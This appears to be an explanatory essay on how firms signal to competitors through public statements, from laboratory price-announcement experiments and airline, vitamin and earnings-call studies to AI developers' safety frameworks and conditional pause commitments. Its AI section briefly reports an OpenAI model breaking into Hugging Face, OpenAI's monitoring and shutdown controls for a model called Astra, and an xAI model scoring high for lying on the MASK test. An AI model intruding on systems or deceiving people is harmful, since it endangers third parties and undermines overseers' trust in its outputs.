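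Even for two identical sellers, the average combines very different outcomes. Of the twelve pairs that could make announcements, five set the same high price most of the time, and another five stayed near the competitive price apart from a few failed attempts to raise it. Across all twelve pairs, the two sellers charged the same price, above the competitive level, in 45 percent of the later periods, compared with 18 percent without communication and more than 90 percent with chat. With so few pairs and such different outcomes, the evidence for the average increase of 10 is weak. The increase is not statistically significant in a comparison of the pairs' average prices (p = 0.27), but it is in a regression on the prices in each period.

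The price increase is better established for two sellers with different costs (p = 0.02), but these sellers hardly ever settled on a common price. Harrington and colleagues think the higher average may come from failed attempts to coordinate. For two identical sellers, the obvious solution is to charge the same price and split the customers equally. Sellers with different costs may also need to agree on how much each will sell, which they cannot express with a single number.

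Sellers who could chat found several ways around this problem. One pair took turns selling at 102 while the other seller stayed out of the market. In another pair, the seller with higher costs charged 82 and limited its sales, which left some customers to buy from its partner at 90, and both made the same profit. A third pair took turns selling at 145, a price so high that they earned very little.

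### Why a third seller made such a difference

The students lost nothing by announcing a price, so the leader could propose one without risk. Yet announcements barely changed prices once there were three sellers. Each seller still faced a risk a minute later, when they had to set a real price without knowing whether the others would charge what they had announced.

The market's profits also gave the students enough reason to keep prices high. Three identical sellers would each have earned 1,120 a period at a price of 102, and 352 at a price of 54. A seller that undercut the others by charging 101 would have earned 2,655 in the one period before they noticed. The fraction (D − C)/(D − N) is then about 0.67. It is 0.75 for four sellers and 0.50 for two. Until period 40 the students knew that another period was coming, and after that the chance was 80 percent, so the chance always exceeded the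 fraction for all three group sizes. The four-seller groups that could chat kept prices high, which confirms that the incentives were strong enough.

The larger groups seem to have lacked confidence in one another. Harrington and colleagues explain that a seller in a pair only has to convince one rival that it will charge a high price. With three sellers, an announcement may convince both rivals, but each may still doubt that the other is convinced. The sellers know that one doubter is enough to spoil the increase. In a chat, all the sellers can say that they agree and see the rest do the same.

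Earlier experiments had also found that announcements do little to raise prices in the long run. Harrington and colleagues list several, including Holt and Davis's *The Effects of Non-binding Price Announcements on Posted-Offer Markets* (1990) and Cason's *Cheap Talk Price Signaling in Laboratory Markets* (1995). Prices generally rose at first when sellers could announce them, then fell until they were little or no higher than without announcements. In the 2016 experiment, prices in four-seller markets also fell, from 63.2 in the first twenty periods to 59.2 in the next twenty, while prices in two-seller markets rose.

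According to the same review, prices tended to be higher when sellers had to pay to send messages or risked a penalty for talking. This fits the idea that free talk is easy to disregard.

A price announcement is also only one way for firms to learn what a rival will do. *Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* tested two ways in experiments with three simple games. Some players could send each other messages, some could see what their opponent had done in the previous round, and some could do neither. Messages and observation both led to more cooperation than no information, and which worked better depended on the game.

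### From students to companies

An experiment can separate causes that occur together in a real market. Harrington and colleagues assigned the rules, and their students faced the same demand and total supply whether or not they could talk. Differences in costs or demand therefore cannot explain why chat raised the price charged by four sellers to 93.4 while announcements left it at 59.2. In the lead additives case, by contrast, nobody could observe the same four companies in the same years without advance notice.

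The price levels are less informative. The students played for small sums, earning between $19 and $34 on average, and had no shareholders or antitrust lawyers. They knew their rivals' costs and the exact demand for the product, and no new seller could enter. The chat groups could also fix prices without risking prison. Harrington and colleagues call the step from students to managers "a precarious leap".

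The computerised buyers are another limitation. Real customers might plan around an announced price, as Du Pont's customers said they did, but the simulated ones could not. The experiment therefore tests whether announcements help sellers coordinate, but not whether they help buyers. According to the paper, the experiment is most relevant to markets where buyers do not receive the announcements or have little use for them.

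Gabrielsen and Gjendemsjø urge authorities to be very cautious about basing policy on such results. If students cooperate in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, they argue, the students must care about something besides the money, and companies may not. They complain that the Dutch competition authority cited experiments in its case against the mobile operators, where it said that cheap talk could reduce or even remove uncertainty between competitors. Their argument is weaker against the experiment by Harrington and colleagues, because its students met the same rivals repeatedly, so sellers who cared only about money could also have gained by keeping prices high.

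Announcements do seem to have worked in the airline industry. If the results carried over directly to companies, the announcements should have failed, because the industry had more than two large firms with different costs. Harrington and colleagues acknowledge this gap. Part of the explanation may be that airlines could say much more than the students. A student announced one number, could not revise it, and had to set a price straight afterwards. Airlines could go back and forth for weeks, which made their fare filings more like the chat than the price announcements.

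The students also could not announce conditional statements such as "I will charge 102 as long as you do", although those in the chat groups could write them. Harrington and colleagues suggest testing announcements of a whole strategy next, and cite the FTC's cases against Valassis and U-Haul as the reason.

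## What the statistical studies find

In a real market, unlike a laboratory market where the experimenter sets the conditions, rivals may say and do the same thing because of what economists call a common shock, an event that affects them all. If fuel becomes more expensive, several airlines may tell investors that they plan to fly less, and then fly less, even if none of them is responding to what the others said. To separate the effects of common shocks from those of signalling, economists look for comparison routes, companies or years with similar conditions but less opportunity or reason to signal.

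### Fares before and after the fare-filing case

In *Did the Airline Tariff Publishing Case Reduce Collusion?*, Miller (2010) studied the government's case against ATP and the eight airlines by comparing parts of the market that the case was more likely to affect with parts that it was less likely to affect. A recession that lowered fares equally in both would not distort the result. She found that fares fell in response to the investigation but rose after the settlement, while the number of tickets sold in the affected markets declined. She concluded that the case had "at best a temporary effect on airline collusion".

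Multimarket contact also became less important and then recovered. Two airlines have multimarket contact when they compete on many routes, so each can punish the other on other routes, as American did in Atlanta when Delta discounted its Chicago fares. The pattern suggests that airlines avoided such retaliation while the government was watching and resumed it later.

Fares fell while the government was still gathering evidence, and rose once the decrees had settled what the airlines could and could not do. This suggests that the airlines could coordinate without the ticket dates and footnote codes that the decrees banned. They may have been afraid of giving the government more evidence, and relaxed after settling. They may also have needed time to learn substitutes, such as the weekend fare increases that the government told American's lawyer it would not challenge. The decrees may still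 have done some good, since fares might have risen further if the airlines had kept the ticket dates.

Miller's comparison does not rule out a shock that mainly hit the affected routes. If a struggling airline cut fares there to raise cash and later recovered, fares would fall and rise in the same way. A surge in demand is a less likely reason for the rise, because the airlines would then normally have sold more tickets, and they sold fewer.

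### Airlines' talk of "capacity discipline"

Airlines also compete on the number of seats they offer, which their executives discuss on earnings calls. In July 2015 the *Washington Post* reported that the Department of Justice was investigating whether American, Delta, Southwest and United had colluded to limit seats. Passengers sued the four airlines, claiming they used public talk of "capacity discipline" to arrange and police the limits. In the lawsuits, the phrase means holding back seats even when demand would fill more.

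Aryal, Ciliberto and Leyden (2021), in *Coordinated Capacity Reductions and Public Communication in the Airline Industry*, tested this claim with 520 transcripts of calls by 11 airlines, from late 2002 to the end of 2016. They counted a call as discussing capacity discipline if an executive used the phrase. Executives sometimes express the idea in other words, so the researchers also used a program to find calls in which "capacity" appeared together with "demand" or "GDP". They read all 248 and counted the 105 that all three thought relevant.

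Some of the statements are easy to classify. In 2008 an Alaska Airlines executive called for "a proportionate reduction in capacity across all carriers in any given market" and said that Alaska would make some reductions, see what its competitors did, and restore the capacity if it found itself "going backwards". This is a conditional statement much like the one Valassis made about coupon booklets. United's promise in 2015 to "remain disciplined in allocating our capacity" is more ambiguous, since any well-run airline puts its planes where they earn the most. Aryal and colleagues counted ambiguous statements too, reasoning that including innocent remarks would make an effect harder to find.

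Talk of this kind came up in 41 percent of calls by the "legacy" airlines, the established carriers such as American, Delta and United, but in only 7 percent of Southwest's, so the study measures talk by the legacy airlines alone. The study links each call to the seats that airlines offered in the next three full months. A route counts as "talking" only if at least two legacy airlines serve it and all of them discussed capacity discipline on their latest calls. If Delta and United both discussed it on calls in April, the routes that only those two serve count from May to July, but a route they share with US Airways counts only if US Airways discussed it too.

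The same airline therefore has both talking and non-talking routes in the same month, and a route can switch between the two. The estimates also account for the number of seats each airline usually offers on each route, anything that affected all of an airline's routes in a given quarter, and trends at each airport.

Aryal and colleagues found that airlines offered 2.0 percent fewer seats when every legacy airline on the route had talked. That is about 240 fewer seats a month for a legacy airline with an average number of seats on a route. Fares were about 0.6 percent higher, but this estimate is imprecise, and the researchers call the evidence on fares preliminary.

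Executives may only have been forecasting weak demand and truthfully telling investors that they would cut flights. If so, an airline that said this should have offered fewer seats whether or not its rivals said it too, including on routes where it had no competitors. The table shows what happened in each case.

| Who had talked about capacity discipline | Change in seats offered |
|---|---|
| Every legacy airline on the route | 2.0% fewer |
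| Only the airline itself, on a route with other legacy airlines | 1.7% more |
| All but one of the legacy airlines on the route | no clear change |
| Every legacy airline on the route except the airline itself | no clear change |
| An airline with no competitors on the route | no clear change |

The fourth row is also evidence against a subtler explanation, that the airlines were pooling what they knew about demand so that all of them could plan better. If they were, an airline that said nothing could still have learned from the others and cut its seats, but such airlines did not.

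Aryal and colleagues also tested six other words that executives used about as often as they discussed capacity discipline, and in similar contexts. Airlines did not offer fewer seats after they had all used one of those words.

These tests make it unlikely that a simple forecast of weak demand explains the pattern, but a common shock still could. The legacy airlines on a route are probably most likely to be unanimous when conditions are at their worst. If airlines in a bad quarter cut seats first on the routes they share, perhaps because those routes earn the least, seats would fall there but not on routes with a single airline, whether or not the talk influenced anyone.

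The behaviour of low-cost airlines somewhat supports this explanation. On routes where all the legacy airlines had talked, the low-cost airlines cut their seats by 3.4 percent, compared with 2.0 percent for the legacy airlines they competed with. An airline outside the arrangement would normally add seats when its rivals hold back. The low-cost airlines may have been quietly following the others or responding to the same bad conditions.

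Two technical results are also reasons for caution. The number of seats on a route tended to be about 0.7 percent higher just before all its legacy airlines began to talk. Aryal and colleagues treat this as reassuring, but it could mean that part of the later fall was a return to normal. And when they define a route by its cities instead of its airports, the effect disappears unless they leave out New York and Washington, which have three airports each. They do not claim to have proved collusion.

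### Does public disclosure replace private contact?

Rivals who can collude in secret have little need to coordinate on an earnings call. Bourveau, She and Žaldokas (2019), in *Corporate Disclosure as a Tacit Coordination Mechanism*, therefore asked whether US companies disclose more to the public when secret collusion becomes riskier. To identify when that risk rose, they used the spread of leniency laws, under which the first cartel member to hand over substantial evidence escapes punishment. A US company that fixes prices with Japanese rivals faces more risk once Japan adopts such a law, because one of those rivals may confess.

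Countries passed these laws in different years, and some mattered more than others to a given US industry. Bourveau and colleagues measured an industry's exposure in each year as

exposure = sum over foreign countries of (share of the industry's 1990 sales imported from the country) × (1 if the country has a leniency law, 0 if not)

Suppose imports from Canada made up 5 percent of an industry's sales in 1990, and imports from Japan 10 percent. The industry's exposure would rise by 0.05 with Canada's law in 1999 and by another 0.10 with Japan's in 2005. The study compares companies in more and less exposed industries from 1994 to 2012.

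One of its two measures of disclosure comes from sales contracts that companies must file with the securities regulator. Companies can ask to black out confidential details such as prices. The other is how often chief executives and finance directors use words such as "product", "customer" and "client" in their opening remarks on earnings calls.

As exposure rose, companies blacked out less of their contracts and talked more about products and customers. For example, three US drug companies stopped hiding contract details after Canada's law, and two storage-device makers did so after Japan's. The changes were larger in concentrated industries, in industries with similar products, and among large companies. Economists expect coordination to be easiest under these conditions.

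A more innocent explanation is that the laws broke up cartels, competition increased, and companies told investors more because they needed to raise money. Bourveau and colleagues offer two findings against this. Companies did not reveal more in their contracts with suppliers, which would be expected if they simply wanted to be more open with investors. Companies that disclosed more also kept their profits up better than those that did not, which is hard to explain if they were raising money to compete harder. The researchers accept that they cannot rule out every alternative.

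When the economist Leslie Marx discussed the paper at an FTC conference, she suggested nearly the opposite explanation, that some companies may have started secret cartels only after the laws passed (Marx 2019). A leniency law can make a cartel more attractive to a company that expects to confess first and escape the fine. The extra disclosure would then be part of explicit collusion, not a replacement for it. The fall in profit margins and prices in exposed industries counts against this, because new cartels should have raised both. But nobody can observe when undiscovered cartels begin, so the data do not settle the question.

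Both measures are also weak evidence of actual signaling, because an executive can say "customer" many times without telling a competitor anything. The contract results are more relevant because a rival can use a price in a contract, but they come from only 414 observations, each covering one company in one year.

Kepler (2021) studied companies that had formed strategic alliances with competitors and so had a lawful reason to talk in private. *Public Communication and Collusion* (Duso, Harrington and colleagues, 2025) reports that Kepler found competitors with private channels rely less on public disclosure. This fits the idea that public and private communication can replace each other. But a company that starts a joint project also has new secrets to keep, and might publish less for that reason.

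Companies may also use public and private communication at the same time. Plaintiffs are suing more than 20 generic drug makers over an alleged conspiracy that included private contacts. During the period of the alleged conspiracy, one of those companies, Lannett, told stock analysts that it tended to be a price leader and planned more price increases, adding that "hopefully, our competitors will follow suit".

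### What a vitamin cartel said in public

Several large vitamin makers pleaded guilty to a secret price-fixing cartel that ran from at least January 1990, and they announced price increases in trade journals throughout it. Marshall, Marx and Raiff (2008), in *Cartel price announcements*, knew of no other study of announcements from a period of admitted collusion. In most research on the subject, nobody knows whether the companies were also meeting in secret.

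The vitamin makers' marketing managers met every quarter to exchange prices and sales figures. Once a year, the companies divided the next year's expected world sales among themselves. When they wanted higher prices, they agreed on the timing and on which company would announce first. The European Commission found that if anyone challenged the increases, the companies could pass them off "as the result of price leadership in an oligopolistic market".

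Marshall and colleagues compared US announcements made before 1985, when they think secret collusion was less likely, with later ones. The later announcements were far more frequent. Most were joint, meaning one company led and others matched it within ninety days, and many gave long notice. Before 1985 the market leader, usually the Swiss company Roche, led nearly all the joint announcements, but afterwards smaller companies often did.

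The change of leader is useful evidence because a small producer acting alone has little reason to go first. If the large producer leads, the small one can charge slightly less and sell everything it can make. If the small one leads, it risks losing its customers to the large one. In the model that Marshall and colleagues use, the smaller company therefore never leads unless the two are colluding explicitly. (By this test the makers of lead additives look less suspicious, since the two largest usually announced first.)

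The timing of the announcements also changed. Changes in costs or demand could make several companies raise prices together, so Marshall and colleagues estimated what made an announcement more likely in a given month. Before 1985, the time since the previous announcement made no clear difference. After 1985, it was the main factor and mattered much more than costs or demand, as one would expect if the companies were following a calendar of meetings.

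The companies probably used the long notice to test buyers as well as other sellers. The cartel had fixed each member's share of sales, and a member that lost customers by raising its price would have to be compensated. With enough notice, the companies could see whether buyers were resisting and, if so, withdraw the increase before anyone's share changed.

The study's description of the 1990s is much more reliable than its claim that the cartel already existed between 1985 and the late 1980s. The companies admitted what they did in the 1990s, but no guilty plea covers the earlier period, so that claim depends on how similar the announcements then were to the later ones. Marshall and colleagues had also worked for customers suing the vitamin makers, and Marshall was the expert on whether the collusion had begun before the dates in the guilty pleas.

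In the vitamin case, the companies had agreed on price increases in private. A competitor or customer reading the trade journals would have seen only one company announce an increase and the others follow, as in lead additives or container shipping. Matching announcements therefore do not show that companies used them to coordinate, which is a problem for studies that look only at public statements.

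### Petrol prices in Australia

Petrol retailers in Australia seem to have coordinated through prices alone. According to Aryal and colleagues' summary, Byrne and de Roos (2019) documented how the retailers used a price transparency programme called Fuelwatch to start and then sustain collusion. Starting it this way is more surprising than sustaining it, because Green, Marshall and Marx had thought that rivals could rarely start colluding without talking first.

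Daily public prices also make it easier to study who leads. If one retailer repeatedly raises its price first when wholesale prices have not risen, and the others follow, a common shock is a less convincing explanation. Aryal and colleagues point out that identifying a leader among the airlines this way would have required something like daily data on what they said, but earnings calls happen only four times a year.

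### How well the studies separate signals from shocks

The studies agree most clearly that companies adjust what they say in public to suit their dealings with competitors. The vitamin makers' announcements changed in ways that fit a secret cartel, companies with private channels disclosed less, and companies disclosed more in industries where secret collusion had become riskier. It is harder to show that the public statements themselves restrained competition. Aryal and colleagues test this most directly and find a small effect with more than one plausible cause.

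A common shock is hardest to rule out in the studies of capacity discipline and leniency laws, because bad conditions can change both what executives say and what their companies do. Miller's comparison removes shocks that affected all parts of the market equally, but not those that mainly affected the parts under suspicion. A common shock is easiest to rule out in the vitamin study because the companies confessed, though they confessed to a private agreement.

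### Searching for signals in earnings calls

A competition authority can start looking for collusion before it answers these questions. Duso and colleagues, including Joseph Harrington, describe a way to search public statements for possible collusion. Economists call such a tool a screen, and it narrows down the companies or industries that deserve a closer look. Most screens use prices or bids, but this one uses about 367,000 transcripts of earnings calls held from 2004 to 2022 by some 15,000 listed companies around the world.

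Duso and colleagues start from lists of single words and two-word phrases that might indicate collusion, drawn from earlier research, antitrust guidelines, Harrington's work on public statements, and conversations with experts. They combine the terms into two indicators, one for talk about the company's strategy and one for references to competitors or the industry. Companies discuss strategy often but competitors less often, so a call that scores high on both is more unusual. The method also accounts for how rivals respond on their own calls. Lannett's statement that it hoped competitors would follow its price increases contains both kinds of talk.

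The European Commission drew on an early version of this analysis before it searched the tyre makers in January 2024. According to Duso and colleagues, this was the first investigation the Commission had opened solely because of its own screening of public data. One of them, Geza Sapi, works in the Commission's cartel department and has been involved in the tyre case, so the paper is partly an account by people who helped put the method into use.

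It is hard to tell how often the screen is wrong because there are few known cases to test it on. Duso and colleagues note that cases in which public statements are the main evidence are rare. Most cartel screens use data from cartels that authorities have already caught, so researchers can check how many a screen would have missed.

The airline study gives a rough idea of how often a simple word search misleads. The program picked out 248 calls, and the three economists judged only 105 of them, or 42 percent, to be relevant. Even in those calls, the airlines only talked about capacity discipline and may not have been colluding. The tyre screen used many more terms and compared companies with their rivals, so its error rate could be quite different.

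A flag can be weak evidence even if the screen is fairly accurate. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 1 percent of the 15,000 companies are trying to signal to their rivals, and that the screen flags 80 percent of these and wrongly flags 5 percent of the others. It would flag 120 companies that are signalling and about 740 that are not, so only about one flag in seven would be right. The screen could still be very useful to an authority, which would have about 860 companies to examine instead of 15,000.

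Industry-wide shocks are likely to cause many of the false alarms. When the price of rubber rises, every tyre maker has reason to talk about higher prices and whether competitors are raising theirs, so each will seem to be responding to the others. Officials using price-based screens deal with this by looking for sudden price changes that no similar change in costs or demand can explain. Those using a word-based screen can likewise check what was happening in the industry when the calls took place.

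A flag can help justify a search in Europe, as it did in Michelin's case. Duso and colleagues think the standard for a search warrant in the United States may be higher. They say they are not accusing any company they mention of collusion. Companies can now read about the method, and executives who know that officials are searching for certain phrases can easily choose different ones.

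## What AI safety frameworks say about competitors

Officials have begun searching earnings-call transcripts by computer because remarks about competitors are easy to miss. Several AI developers, by contrast, describe in publicly available safety frameworks how their safeguards may change if competitors are more or less careful than they are. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that the major US developers promised at a 2024 summit in Seoul to keep such frameworks and follow them. The article draws on the Midas Project's record of how companies have changed or broken their policies.

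### From a threshold to a pause

In a safety framework, a developer names dangerous capabilities and the safeguards for each. It usually also says what it will do until those safeguards are ready, such as postponing a release, keeping the model from its own staff, or stopping training.

OpenAI went through this process in the summer of 2026 with a model called Astra. Its Preparedness Framework has a "Critical" level for cybersecurity, which covers models that can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 7 August OpenAI said Astra might have reached that level, and paused internal work on it until it met stricter security controls. The work was still on hold on 18 August, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*.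 The new controls included isolating workloads from outside networks and a monitoring system meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. On 1 September OpenAI concluded that Astra met the threshold, the first of its models to do so, and needed stronger safeguards.

It is hard to tell how much of this restraint came from the framework. Another OpenAI model had recently broken into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, so the company had reason to tighten security anyway. OpenAI said the new measures were not only a response to that breach, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

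Competitors could learn from these announcements that OpenAI was holding Astra back and roughly why, but not how much work had stopped. OpenAI also decided for itself whether Astra had reached the threshold and whether the controls were good enough. In November it published more detail. According to the Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI now trains models without an internet connection and can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. Competitors can copy these measures, but they can't check whether OpenAI is using them.

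### How Anthropic's promise to pause became conditional

Anthropic published its first framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the policy's central promise, that the company's system of safety levels "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind. A second version in October 2024 loosened the testing rules, for example by allowing up to six months between full assessments instead of three, but kept the commitment not to train or release models without adequate safeguards.

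Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) justifies the change by arguing that the danger to society depends on what every developer does. If one paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief scientist, told *TIME* that the company could not make commitments on its own while competitors were "blazing ahead".

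Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, gave a different reason. Gallagher quotes him as saying that the policy created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". If the company must stop when it finds that a model is dangerous, everyone who works there has a reason to hope it finds otherwise. Karnofsky did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements under this pressure. Any strict threshold would create such pressure, but it is worse when a pause would let competitors get ahead.

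People disagree about how much Anthropic changed its policy. One participant in an online discussion, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, argued that readers had naturally understood the old policy as unconditional, and that the move to a conditional one was "massive". Anthropic now also describes the old policy as applying whatever other developers did. But in a footnote to the 2024 version, Anthropic said it might lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a dangerous threshold without equivalent ones, so the old promise was less absolute than either account suggests. The footnote was still a much smaller qualification than the new policy's, because it covered an exceptional case, while the new policy treats competitors' conduct as a main reason for what the company will and won't promise.

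The change may also have made later promises less believable. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Mowshowitz reported that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now gave no weight to such commitments from AI companies. Carlton and colleagues had argued that rivals respond to a firm's promises only if it has a reputation for keeping them. On that view, the change would have made competitors less likely to believe the new commitments about them that Anthropic was making at the same time.

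In April 2026 Anthropic revised the policy to say more clearly that it could still pause whenever it thought that appropriate. The current text adds that the company "would strongly consider" pausing even where no commitment applies. AirTran's chief executive used almost the same words about charging for bags.

### Anthropic's three commitments about competitors

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's safety framework took effect on 8 July 2026. In it, Anthropic separates what it plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures on its own. An appendix describes three situations in which Anthropic will respond to competitors.

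If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This commitment ends if Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead.

If the developer has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make the same strong argument, it will delay until it can match or exceed their overall level of safety.

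If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay anything.

The most likely situation may be that several developers are close together and one of them is careless, which none of these commitments covers well. Anthropic would have no duty to delay, because it would not be clearly ahead and its competitors would not all be careful. One careless competitor is enough to cancel the commitment to match the others. If Anthropic had four close competitors, and each independently had an 80 percent chance of being careful enough, the chance that all four were would be only about 41 percent. The laboratory markets with more than two sellers may have had the same weakness when the sellers could only announce prices. Anthropic also concedes that it will often lack the information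 to tell whether a commitment applies.

Anthropic's commitment to delay while in the lead is also an odd offer to competitors, because it gives them no reason to hold back. A petrol station that raises its price first gives its rival a reason to follow, because it will lower the price again if the rival does not. A competitor that is behind Anthropic can use the delay to catch up without slowing down itself, and the delay ends once it has caught up. Anthropic's restraint may still be useful to the public, since it buys time for safety work.

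The meaning of "highly capable" began to matter in practice in November 2026. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the policy's threshold for automating AI research. One way to reach that threshold is for the pace of AI progress to double, probably because AI is doing much of the research. In the policy's example, developers normally gain a factor of three in a year from more computing power and another factor of three from better methods, which makes progress ninefold. At double the pace, a year's progress would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

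Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that on 10 November Anthropic told investors it had determined, from its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, that it had met this threshold. A day earlier it had said that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, probably had not. The commitments to delay apply to models, and it was not clear that Anthropic had a model that met the threshold. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications. Even on the strictest reading, the policy requires no automatic pause. Anthropic's plan at this threshold includes ambitious security research, keeping and analysing records of all critical development work, and submitting its risk reports to outside review. Whether it must also delay depends on where its competitors are.

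### The other developers' clauses

By contrast, OpenAI added a clause in April 2025 saying that it might adjust its own requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI said it would first confirm that the risks had changed, publicly acknowledge the adjustment, and determine that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, so the clause may change.

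Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that some safeguards do society much less good if only one developer uses them, so its own adoption of the framework might depend on whether others adopted something similar. A competitor could read this as encouragement to adopt safeguards or as a warning about what would happen if it did not.

Meta's framework, published the same month, took other companies' conduct into account less directly. Its thresholds depended on whether a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic outcome. If a competitor's model already gave attackers the same help, Meta's model would be less likely to meet that test. A careless competitor could in effect raise the level at which Meta had to act, although Meta made no promise or threat about competitors' conduct.

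The xAI rule that Gallagher discusses depends only on xAI's own model. Under its August 2025 framework, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, saying the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. The exception is unconvincing, but outsiders could at least compare the score with the limit. They have no such way to check whether all of Anthropic's competitors can make "a strong argument" about catastrophic risk.

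| Clause | What it depends on | What the developer says it will do | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, when ahead | No competitor is close to a highly capable model | Delay until risk is contained or the lead is gone | Restraint that ends if competitors catch up |
| Anthropic, when competitors are careful | All close competitors have strong safety measures | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary | Promise to match restraint |
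| Anthropic, affordable improvements | One competitor has a better safeguard at similar cost | Try hard to match it, without necessarily delaying | Weaker promise to match restraint |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Possibly lower its own requirements | Warning that it may match a lack of restraint |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Whether others adopt similar measures | Possibly make its own adoption depend on theirs | Both |
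| Meta, February 2025 | Whether the model "uniquely" enables a catastrophe | Apply its thresholds to what the model adds | Neither, though competitors' conduct can affect the result |
| xAI, rule on the MASK test | Its own model's score | Not deploy a model above the limit | Neither |

In Harrington's terms, the promises and warnings are conditional statements, and in theory a warning can sustain restraint as well as a promise can. Like a shop's promise to match any lower price, a developer's warning that it will lower its safeguards to match a competitor's leaves that competitor with less to gain from weakening them. OpenAI's version is weaker than a price match because OpenAI says it will keep its safeguards above the competitor's, so the competitor keeps part of its advantage. This limit is sensible for the public's sake, because an AI developer that retaliates by removing safeguards puts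 much of the risk on other people, whereas drivers benefit when a petrol station retaliates by cutting its price.

### Anthropic's statement of June 2026

Anthropic came closest to making a direct offer in a June 2026 essay, separate from its framework, on AI systems that might one day design their own successors. It wrote that "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that the other developers near the frontier did the same and everyone could verify it (quoted in Felstead, 2026, *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*). Anthropic thought a useful pause would require several well-funded developers in more than one country to stop under the same conditions and to agree on what would trigger the pause, what would end it, and who would decide.

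Anthropic is offering to follow its competitors, as AirTran did, but with more conditions. AirTran needed only one competitor to introduce a bag fee, which everyone could see. Anthropic needs several competitors to stop work inside their own data centres, where outsiders can't easily observe it. If every company made the same offer, each could wait indefinitely for the others to stop.

One solution would be reliable verification. Developers could then agree to stop on the same day, and each would need to be confident only that the others would still be stopped the next day. But the essay gave no working method. *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the technology blog Tech Trenches, dismissed the offer as "a pledge that never has to be kept, because one of them never will". That is a fair description of the near term, but it is too harsh if the offer encourages others to work on verification,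 because Anthropic would find it awkward to refuse once a method existed.

Anthropic's later statements made its position less clear. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interpreted the company's October share prospectus as saying that it would admit outside evaluators but would slow down only if the rest of the industry did. The following month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he wanted to slow it. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next major model by at least six weeks, without making the delay conditional on what competitors did.

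A company could reject a general pause, want the industry to slow down together, and take six weeks for its own security work without contradicting itself. But a competitor predicting whether Anthropic would match a longer pause would have to choose between a conditional yes in June and something close to a no in November.

### Signals to competitors or explanations of risk?

The clauses could signal to competitors how to obtain restraint or what will happen if they abandon it. They could also explain to governments, customers and staff why a developer's safeguards should depend on the danger around it. This explanation rests on marginal risk, the danger that one developer's model adds to the danger already present. For example, protecting one model does little to stop someone from getting help with a biological weapon if a competitor's unprotected model will provide it, but does a great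 deal if every other model is protected.

Marginal risk therefore gives a developer a reason to relax when competitors are careless and to be strict when they are careful. It can explain OpenAI's warning and most of Anthropic's promises without assuming that either company wants to influence competitors. It is a weaker explanation for Anthropic's commitment to copy affordable improvements, which applies whatever competitors are doing.

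Several parts of Anthropic's policy seem meant for people other than competitors. If the company relies heavily on a marginal risk argument to justify going ahead, its board and the trust that helps govern it must approve the decision. Whenever it uses such an argument, it must also describe in its public risk report what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation. At least 200 employees receive the full report. Anthropic also hopes that ambitious public goals will lead its own teams to prioritize safety work.

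Competition for staff may also spread safety practices. Amodei describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had persuaded them. He says that once a few have done so, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". If he is right, this can happen without any conditional promise, because competitors copy the practice to attract good researchers. His account is based on his own company's experience, and he has an interest in believing it.

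Other passages are plainly about influencing competitors. Anthropic introduces its three commitments by saying they may help avoid a "race to the bottom" if other developers take safety seriously and "invest in legible demonstrations that they are doing so". If Anthropic were writing only for customers, it would not need to tell competitors what evidence to produce. OpenAI's November 2026 post *People must remain in control of the future* went somewhat further. It proposed shared limits so that more cautious developers would not be at a disadvantage, and ended with a commitment that "every frontier lab should be willing to make", which Harrington would call a recommendation.

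In the same post, OpenAI published its models' progress in perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. It considers the figures commercially sensitive but hopes they will help create a common measure of AI progress. Few customers would choose a product by its perplexity. Competitors could use the figures to see how fast OpenAI is moving, but so could a government that wanted to set thresholds. The choice of measure therefore does not show that OpenAI was speaking mainly to competitors.

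The clauses are far less precise signals than Valassis's offer to its only competitor. The frameworks give no dates or quantities and don't identify the competitors they mean. To apply its April 2025 clause, OpenAI would need to know how other labs' standards compare with its own, but it admits that it increasingly makes important safety decisions "without knowing whether other labs are operating according to comparable standards".

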